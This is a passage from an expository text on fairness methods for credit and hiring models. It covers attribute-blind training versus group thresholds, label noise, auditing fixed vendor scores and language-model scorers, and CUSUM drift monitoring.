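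The extension especially helps post-processing, because it lets a bank that buys its scores from a vendor use Article 4a. The fourth condition appears to stop the bank from sending data on its applicants' ethnicity to the vendor for retraining, but the bank could keep the data and set thresholds itself.

The fifth condition poses a problem for group thresholds. A bank needs past applicants' group labels only until it has set the thresholds, but it needs every future applicant's label to apply them. A regulator could question whether collecting labels permanently is strictly necessary if a blind method works almost as well. This is an interpretation of the text and not settled law.

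Sex is not one of the special categories, so a bank does not need Article 4a to process it. But the article covers only the use of data. Equal-treatment law determines whether a bank may then treat people differently by sex or ethnicity.

### Long hair and years of experience

A blind constrained model may thus be the only lawful way for an employer or lender to narrow a gap. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that it is often a worse way to do so. They examine methods that use the protected attribute in training but withhold it from the finished model. They object that such models treat groups differently through proxies, reorder people within a group, and lose more accuracy than group thresholds do.

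Lipton and colleagues' first example is an invented hiring dataset of 2,000 people. Past employers hired only on experience, and women averaged 5 years of it while men averaged 11. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. Lipton and colleagues trained a model with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, giving it experience and hair length but not sex. The model nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. Past employers had hired people with 12 years' experience about 99% of the time, but the model rejected several short-haired women with at least that much experience who would have been hired before. It also hired several less experienced, long-haired men who would previously have been rejected.

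Employers are unlikely to give a model data on hair length, so Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the researchers introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features revealed little about sex, and a model trained to predict sex from them had an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. Even so, the constrained model favoured applicants whose features were more typical of women. It rejected 43 applicants whom the unconstrained model would have admitted, including five women.

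Disparity here is the women's admission rate as a percentage of the men's. The unconstrained model reached 71.4%, and the blind constrained model could not exceed 77.6%. Group thresholds reached only 78.3% at the same accuracy as the blind constrained model, but they could reach about 100% by giving up less than one further percentage point of accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets, with sex or marital status as the protected attribute. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's.

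| Dataset | Ordinary model | Blind constrained model | Group thresholds, same accuracy as the blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% |

These figures exaggerate the harm done by blindness, because they come from a single method that constrains average distances instead of actual rates. On the credit data, the method reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%, which made it easy for group thresholds to do better. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the method's approximations limit the parity it can reach.

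Their theorem holds for any method. Because group thresholds are optimal, a blind rule that approves the same share of each group cannot be more accurate, and it is less accurate unless it selects the same people. A flexible blind model can match the thresholds exactly if the features fully encode group membership, but Lipton and colleagues see no reason why such a model should be less legally suspect than one that uses the label openly.

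Blind constraints can also create bad incentives. Lipton and colleagues note that engineers could improve the results by adding features that predict group membership but are irrelevant to the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such models may amplify the injustices they are meant to reduce once they affect people's incentives. For example, the hiring model would give women a reason to grow their hair longer.

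### Why blindness might still matter

One reply is that the law can reasonably distinguish between designing a rule and applying it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black ones. But the Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Lipton and colleagues accept that blind constrained training fits this distinction well. The engineer considers race while designing the model, which then applies the same rule to everyone.

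The distinction may also affect public trust. A bank with a blind model can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that anyone with the same record would have received the same answer. A bank that uses group thresholds cannot say this, but with a good score it can promise, as the first bank cannot, that everyone from the applicant's own group who got a loan was at least as likely to repay as the applicant. Many people may care more about the first assurance, but experiments on accuracy do not test public opinion.

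Leaving race and sex out of the decision is useful where a statute explicitly forbids group-specific cut-offs, or where the bank cannot collect that information. It does not ensure that a model treats people on their merits, and regulators who look at intent may see little difference between using a proxy and using race or sex directly.

### Post-processing without the label

Post-processing can be attribute-blind too. Zeng and colleagues extend their optimal rules to work when the protected attribute is unavailable at prediction. For demographic parity, the result is the blind rule described under in-processing, which adjusts each applicant's threshold according to the estimated probability that they belong to each group. If the groups differ in size, the rule divides each probability by that group's share of the population. The bank needs one model for repayment and another for group membership.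 For equal opportunity, it needs the probability that an applicant both belongs to a group and would repay.

Suppose the bank with four score values also knows whether applicants live in the east or west of the city. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and 80% of group 0 live in the west while 80% of group 1 live in the east. Knowing where applicants live doesn't improve the bank's predictions of repayment. The rule applies a surcharge of just above 0.28 to approvals in group 0 and an equal discount in group 1. It approves everyone with a score of 0.8, refuses everyone with 0.2, and treats the rest as follows.

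| Score and area | Group 0 | Group 1 | Common threshold of 0.5 | Blind fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, west | 240 | 40 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.6, east | 60 | 160 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.4, west | 160 | 60 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.4, east | 40 | 240 | Refuse | Approve |

The bank now approves exactly half of each group, with 64.4% accuracy. Group-specific rules achieve the same parity with 66% accuracy. The blind rule also has the fault that Lipton and colleagues describe, because it refuses 40 members of group 1 who score 0.6 and approves 240 who score 0.4.

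The loss of accuracy depends on how well the features reveal group membership. If 90% of each group lived on their own side, the best blind rule would be 65.4% accurate. At 70%, its accuracy would fall to 60.9%, and the bank would have to refuse some people with a score of 0.8 or lend to some with 0.2. If the areas were equally mixed, no blind rule that equalised the approval rates could be more than 50% accurate. The score would then be the only clue to group membership, and the bank would have to give up all the accuracy the score provides.

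Training under a constraint could produce the same blind rule and so make the same decision about every applicant. Post-processing, however, requires an explicit estimate of each applicant's race or sex, which looks much more like a deliberate proxy than a set of trained weights does. A US lender would therefore probably find the post-processed version harder to defend, even though it is no less fair.

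### Wrong and missing labels

Errors in group labels can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose the bank may use recorded labels, but a random fifth of the labels in each group are wrong. With a common threshold of 0.5, the recorded groups have approval rates of 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 percentage points, but the true gap is 40. If the bank then adjusts the recorded groups' thresholds until their approval rates match, using a lottery for applicants at the margin, a true gap of about 23 points remains.

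If the bank knows the error rate, it can treat the recorded label as a clue, like the area in the previous example. It can then achieve real parity with 64.4% accuracy, so random errors of this size would reduce accuracy by only 1.6 points if the bank corrects for them. Errors that are more common among certain kinds of applicants are harder to correct. Pre-processing and in-processing have the same problem because they learn from the same labels.

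When group labels are missing, the bank has to rely on predicted group membership. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* gives a method that adjusts the base model's predictions by a weighted combination of the predicted memberships, using a linear programme to find the weights. If the base model and the group predictor are both Bayes-optimal, so is the resulting rule. Otherwise, the rule may lose accuracy, but it still meets the fairness criterion if the group predictor is multicalibrated.

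Ordinary calibration would not be enough. A predictor that gave every applicant a 50% chance of belonging to group 1 would be calibrated for the bank's applicants as a whole. The bank would then calculate that a common threshold of 0.5 leaves no gap, although the real gap is 40 points. Group 1 makes up only 20% of the people with a score of 0.8, but 80% of those with a score of 0.2. The predictor has to be right on average among the people the rule approves, and multicalibration on suitable sets of people ensures this.

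To train and check such a predictor, the bank needs correct labels for at least a sample of people like its own applicants. A predictor developed on the general population may be wrong for the bank's applicants, and people who volunteer their race or sex may differ from those who do not. In the US, Regulation B also bars lenders from considering an applicant's decision to withhold this information, so they cannot set a separate threshold for people without a label. During the CFPB's consultation, some commenters asked whether lenders may lawfully use estimated group membership even to check their own compliance.

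## Auditing and reusing a model that stays fixed

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from a vendor. It sends each applicant's details and receives an estimated probability of repayment, but the contract gives it no access to the vendor's data, code or model. The bank finds that among applicants who would repay, those in group 1 get loans less often than those in group 0, and it wants to narrow the gap.

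### What the bank can change

Reweighing would require the vendor's training records, and the vendor would have to retrain its model. The bank could instead repair applicants' features before sending them to the vendor. But the vendor fitted its model to ordinary features, so the bank could find out how repaired ones affect the score only by trying them. If the vendor looks up credit histories itself, the bank has no features to repair. In-processing requires control of the vendor's training objective, and even a helpful vendor has other customers who may want a different fairness criterion or none.

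Vendors retrain on their own schedules, and some services return predictions without revealing how the model was built. Users who can't change the model can still change the decision rule applied to its predictions. Narla (2026) studies post-processing for this reason in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*.

As a partial exception, the bank can train its own small model under a fairness constraint, using the vendor's score as one input alongside any other information the bank has. This is in-processing on top of a fixed model. Unlike adjusting thresholds, it can add information that the vendor's score lacks, but the bank then has a second model to maintain.

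### The records it needs

To set group thresholds, the bank needs past applicants' scores and groups, as well as their outcomes if the criterion is based on error rates. Outcomes arrive late, so with records like those in Hardt and colleagues' credit study, the bank would be setting today's thresholds using people who applied about two years ago. It would also have to ask the vendor to score those old applications with the current model.

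The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it has always used a threshold of 0.5, it has no repayment records for the applicants a lower threshold would admit, such as those with a score of 0.4. It could buy data on how they repaid other lenders, or approve a small random sample of them and wait to see who repays.

The number of people in each group limits how precisely the bank can measure a gap. A true positive rate of 80% measured on 100 repayers has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. The margin falls to about four points with 400 repayers and two with 1,600. The margin for a difference between two groups is wider, about 5.5 points with 400 repayers in each, so the bank could not confirm that a gap was below five points.

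Finally, the records should be new to the model. Scores often look more accurate for people in the training data than for anyone else, so thresholds chosen using those people's records may not suit new applicants. A bank that reports its customers' repayments to a credit bureau may have supplied some of the vendor's training data without knowing it. Applications made after the vendor trained the model are safer. The bank also needs a separate set of records to check the finished rule.

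### One post-processor on eight tasks

Narla's results show how much these requirements matter. Narla applied the same tool, ThresholdOptimizer from the Fairlearn software package, to models for eight prediction tasks. The models were logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, all with default settings. Three tasks omitted random forests, leaving 21 combinations of model and task. The table shows the largest gap between any two groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points, before and after the tool imposed demographic parity.

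| Task and protected attribute | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 54.5 → 71.4 | 56.8 → 71.4 | 85.7 → 57.1 |
| Census income, race | 30.1 → 34.8 | 29.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 37.3 |
| Law school, race | 32.9 → 1.1 | – | 35.1 → 3.0 |
| Law school again, without race as an input | 32.9 → 1.0 | 33.6 → 1.2 | 34.2 → 1.4 |
| School mathematics, sex | 21.2 → 1.0 | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.7 → 21.5 |
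| Use of healthcare, race | 6.9 → 1.3 | 8.9 → 25.3 | 9.2 → 1.3 |
| Consumer loans, income band | 1.8 → 1.9 | – | 2.4 → 1.8 |
| Farm loans, type of business | 0.5 → 1.6 | – | 0.9 → 3.1 |

The gap narrowed in nine of the 14 cases where it had started above 20 points, and widened in three of the four where it had started below five. Two of the tasks use the same law school data, and dropping one of them changes nine of 14 to six of 11 or seven of 12, depending on which is dropped.

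All five failures among the large gaps came from the way Narla had measured the gap or fitted the thresholds. Four were in the COMPAS and census tasks, where some groups were tiny. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A group of one person has a positive rate of either 0% or 100%, so it can determine the largest gap by itself. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the tool narrowed the gap for all six models on these two tasks. For boosted trees on the census data, the gap had risen from 30.2 to 37.3 points with every group included, but it fell from 30.2 to 7.8 without the small groups. In COMPAS, the excluded groups held only eight of the 1,235 test records, which is too few to judge whether the rule treats their members well.

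The fifth failure was the random forest for school mathematics. Narla had set the thresholds on the same records that trained the models, as the examples in Fairlearn's documentation do. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. With thresholds set on a held-out quarter of the training data, the gap fell from 23.5 to 0.7 points instead of rising to 36.3. The same change reversed the failure in the healthcare task. It made the improvements smaller for logistic regression and boosted trees, perhaps because holding out records leaves fewer for training.

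Narla proposes a rule of thumb that post-processing is likely to help when the gap exceeds 20 points and to do harm when it is below five. The evidence for the lower limit is weak. In two lending datasets, the gap grew by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and the original gaps were small partly because the models rarely predicted default. The boosted model for farm loans predicted default for about 2% of businesses, which leaves little room for a difference in percentage points. It flagged partnerships 0.65 times as often as corporations before the correction and 1.04 times as often afterwards, so a lender that looked at ratios would conclude that the tool had reduced the disparity.

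The ratio of flagging rates between income groups is misleading too. In the consumer loan data, the boosted model originally flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The tool brought this ratio to 0.97, but only by raising the share of predicted defaulters from under 4% to about 40% in every income band, when 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Much of this rise probably came from a change of objective rather than from the fairness constraint. The original models used a standard threshold, while the tool searched for thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters as much total weight as the larger group of non-defaulters. Narla did not test that objective without a fairness constraint, so the two effects cannot be separated. The study's estimates of lost accuracy, which were as high as 15.9 points on the law school data,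 mix the same two effects.

The gap in error rates narrowed in 15 of the 21 combinations under an equalized odds constraint. A bank should therefore expect post-processing to work in most cases, but it should compare each group's approval and error rates before and after, as well as the gap between groups.

### Changing the rule without changing the model

Once the bank has reliable thresholds, it can change them without asking the vendor for anything. Other customers can use the same score in other ways. If the vendor supplies the four-valued score from earlier sections, four lenders could use it like this:

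| What the lender wants | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | Scores 0.8 and 0.6 (70%) | Scores 0.8 and 0.6 (30%) |
| Lowest cost when a bad loan costs three times as much as a lost customer | Score 0.8 (40%) | Score 0.8 (10%) |
| Error rates within five points, with many loans | Scores 0.8 and 0.6 (70%) | Scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 (60%) |
| Equal approval rates | Score 0.8 and a third of those with 0.6 (50%) | Scores 0.8 and 0.6 and two-thirds of those with 0.4 (50%) |

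With constrained training, the vendor would generally need a separate model for each set of aims. A single score can serve every set of aims if it is good enough, and multicalibration is one way to guarantee that it is.

The third lender could also phase in its rule by first approving only half of the people in group 1 with a score of 0.4, which would reduce the gap in both error rates from 33.3 to 18.3 points. If it later dropped the adjustment, the next applicant would get the decision that the original threshold gives, but the loans already made would stand. The lender must also keep the vendor's original scores, because it can't apply a new threshold to final decisions.

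### Language models as fixed scorers

The fixed model may be a general-purpose language model that the bank accesses over the internet. To get a score, the bank describes an applicant in words, asks a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model assigns to each answer. Nobody has trained the model for this task, so the bank has little reason to assume the score is close to optimal.

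Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 language models on predicting income from US census data. Many ranked people well. The best had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression and 0.90 for boosted trees, both trained on 1.5 million records. But the language models' probabilities were far from the real frequencies, with average errors between 0.14 and 0.63, compared with 0.03 or less for logistic regression and boosted trees. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had an AUC of 0.86 but was only 70% accurate at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 74% for logistic regression.

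Thresholds set using real outcomes can correct for scores that misstate the true probabilities, even when the error differs by group. In the two worst models, Black people's scores were on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than those of Asian people with the same true probability of a high income. A common threshold would therefore require Black people to have a higher true probability than Asian people, and a lower threshold for Black people would make the decisions more accurate and more equal.

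The bank has to make these checks on its own task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested four models on 31 datasets and found that scores were often consistently too high or too low. A model's performance also varied widely across columns of the same dataset, so doing well on one column was little evidence that it would do well on another.

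Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, build fair classifiers from closed language models in three steps:

1. Ask the model to predict the outcome and also the person's group, so that the final rule can be attribute-blind.
2. Use labelled examples and logistic regression to turn the answers into calibrated probabilities.
3. Give these probabilities to a standard fairness method as its only inputs.

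The last step can use post-processing or in-processing, since the reductions approach, an in-processing method, also works on these inputs. When the outcome is income and the groups are defined by sex, the method reduces each person to four numbers, one for each combination of outcome and group. This worked better than training on the 97 original features when there were fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples, but with more examples its performance levelled off and training on the original features overtook it. The method therefore suits a lender with few records, but a bank with many would do better to train its own model.

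Since September 2026, companies have also sold decision models, which return a probability for each option the user lists and produce no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews the first 28 papers about them, mostly on Jev, a commercial model whose internal design is secret. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev's probabilities for multiple-choice questions are well calibrated, but that it answers yes too often when users ask separately about each of many possible labels. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Jev was well calibrated on examination questions but overconfident on patient descriptions, of which there were only 52.

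Some of these scores are also coarse. Jev gives probabilities in steps of 0.01. Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, asked current models to score 10,000 payment transactions. GPT-6 Astra used 266 different scores, Claude Fable 5.1 used 114, and OpenAI's Decisions API used fewer than 50. Coarser scores more often require a lottery to match two groups' error rates. None of the general models found any of the rare positive cases at the false positive rate Visa works with. A small language model the Visa team had trained on billions of transactions found 38%. Adjusting thresholds could not make up for such a poor first stage on a task like this.

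Thresholds for a language model apply only to the exact question the bank used when it set them. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) changed the order of the answer options in tests of social bias on 12 models. The share of answers that changed ranged from none to 73%. Repeating the same question can also change the result. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models score 572 CVs seven times. On average, any one run left out about 30% of the people on GPT-6 Luna's usual five-person shortlists, compared with 3% for Jev. Adding a name or a demographic detail to a CV changed Luna's shortlists by a similar amount. An auditor who ran such a test once could easily mistake this instability for bias, or miss a real bias that it hid.

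Even a perfect score can appear to fail an audit. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a credit market in which they knew every company's true probability of default. They measured the largest calibration error across 45 groups and ten ranges of scores. The true probabilities had some measured error at every sample size tested, because the largest of many noisy differences is rarely zero. An auditor should therefore compare a vendor's measured error with the error a perfect score would have on a sample of the same size.

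### What an auditor can trace

Anyone with the decisions, outcomes and group labels can measure a disparity, whichever method the bank used. The three families differ in how easily an auditor can find out what the fairness adjustment did.

| Family | Where the adjustment is | What an auditor needs to see decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-processing | A threshold for each group | Stored scores, group labels and thresholds |
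| In-processing | The model's parameters | Training data and code, and a second model trained without the constraint |
| Pre-processing | The training records | The original data or a record of every change, and a second model trained on them |

Suppose the bank uses thresholds of 0.5 for group 0 and 0.3 for group 1. An auditor can apply 0.5 to everyone in the stored records and see that the adjustment changed the decision for 300 people, the members of group 1 with a score of 0.4. Of these, 120 repaid and 180 defaulted. The auditor can identify each person affected and calculate the policy's gains and losses.

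A constrained model has no comparable list. Retraining without the constraint changes many parameters at once, and some of the difference between the two models may be due to chance in training. Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing can show how informative the constrained model's score is, but it does not recover the decisions an unconstrained model would have made.

Changes to the training data can be the hardest to trace if nobody documents them. After Kamiran and Calders' massaging, for example, the relabelled defaulters are recorded in the same way as people who repaid. Reweighing is easier to check because a formula determines its weights, but the auditor still has to retrain the model to see their effect.

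*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared a language model's decisions on mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically white or typically Black. Approval rates did not differ significantly, but the paper reports bias in the model's internal workings, so an output test that finds no disparity on one set of applications does not guarantee the same result on another.

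### When the visible rule is not enough

Thresholds are easy to audit only if they give the same decision every time. Narla fixed the random seed, which determines a program's random choices, for all the underlying models, but identical runs of the ThresholdOptimizer still produced different results. The tool chose randomly between thresholds and had its own seed setting, which Narla had left empty. Setting it in all 22 places where the code made predictions solved the problem.

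A fixed seed lets an auditor reproduce a whole batch of decisions, but it may not be enough to reproduce one applicant's decision. If the program draws random numbers in sequence, each result depends on the order in which applicants are processed. The bank should store each applicant's draw and the probability of approval that applied, so that it can prove it followed its rule. An applicant rejected by the draw would still have nothing to correct or dispute, which makes an appeal almost pointless.

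Thresholds that are easy to audit also create legal risk, because a plaintiff can use them as evidence where the law forbids setting thresholds by race. This gives banks a reason to prefer methods that are harder to inspect, even if the outcomes are no fairer.

Equal approval rates can also hide a bad score. Suppose the vendor knows so little about group 1 that it gives all 1,000 applicants in that group a score of 0.4, while group 0's scores stay as they were. The bank approves half of each group, choosing at random in group 1. Of the approved applicants, 76% in group 0 would repay, compared with 40% in group 1. A reliable applicant in group 1 would have no better chance of a loan than anyone else in the group. An auditor would discover this by calculating the AUC of the original score within each group, which is 0.73 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. Audits should therefore cover the score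 as well as the decisions.

### Watching for drift

A rule that works at first can stop working when the applicants change or the vendor updates its model. Suppose a new version lowers every score in group 1 by 0.15 and the bank changes nothing. People who used to score 0.4 now score 0.25 and fall below the threshold of 0.3. Group 1's approval rate drops from 60% to 30%, and the gap between the groups grows from ten points to 40.

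Narla proposes monitoring the gap with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that adds up small excesses over time. The monitor tolerates a gap of ten points plus one point of slack. In the usual form of this method, if g is the gap in period t, the running total is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + g_t − 0.11),

and the monitor raises an alert when S exceeds 0.1. A steady gap of 15 points adds four points each period and triggers an alert in the third. The bank's jump to 40 points would trigger one immediately. A monitor that judged each period separately would have to choose between ignoring small, lasting increases and reacting to every brief fluctuation.

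Narla tested the monitor on simulated drift, in which each corrected model's gap moved steadily 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor flagged nine of the 21 models within two periods of deployment, because the correction had never brought their gaps below ten points. It flagged another five, all using the law school data, seven or eight periods after the drift began. It never flagged the remaining seven, including a model whose gap rose from one point to about 13, because the simulation ended before the excess had accumulated enough to trigger a flag. These results show how the monitor responds to a drift pattern that Narla designed, but not how often or how fast real models drift.

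A bank can calculate approval rates at once, but it cannot monitor equalized odds until it knows who defaulted, which may take two years. In small groups, chance alone can produce a gap of more than ten points in some months, and the monitor would add these gaps up. To detect changes by the vendor sooner, the bank could submit the same stored applications every week and compare the scores.

### Who answers for the outcome?

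When a vendor owns the score and a bank sets the thresholds, each can blame the other for a disparity. The vendor can say that it only estimates probabilities, and the bank that it only applies the vendor's estimates.

It seems reasonable to hold each company responsible for what it controls. The bank chooses the criterion, sets the thresholds and decides whether to keep buying the score. US credit law places its duties on lenders, and a bank could not excuse unlawful thresholds by saying it had bought the score. The vendor controls how well the score ranks people within each group. It should report this for every group it can measure, announce updates in advance and keep the old version running while its customers set new thresholds. If the score is uninformative about group 1, the bank can complain or change vendors, but it cannot fix the problem with a threshold.

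Often neither company can measure error rates on its own, because the vendor may have no group labels and the bank may have no outcomes for the people it refused. Privacy law may prevent them from pooling individual records. The bank could still calculate error rates for its own borrowers and send the vendor only the totals.

Both companies may also try to correct the same disparity. Suppose the vendor, without telling its customers, adds 0.2 to every score in group 1, and the bank keeps its threshold of 0.3 for that group. Even applicants with an original score of 0.2 now pass, so the bank approves everyone in group 1 and 70% of group 0. A regulator who examined only the vendor's model or only the bank's thresholds would see a plausible correction. The regulator could find the fault only if both companies disclosed what they had done.
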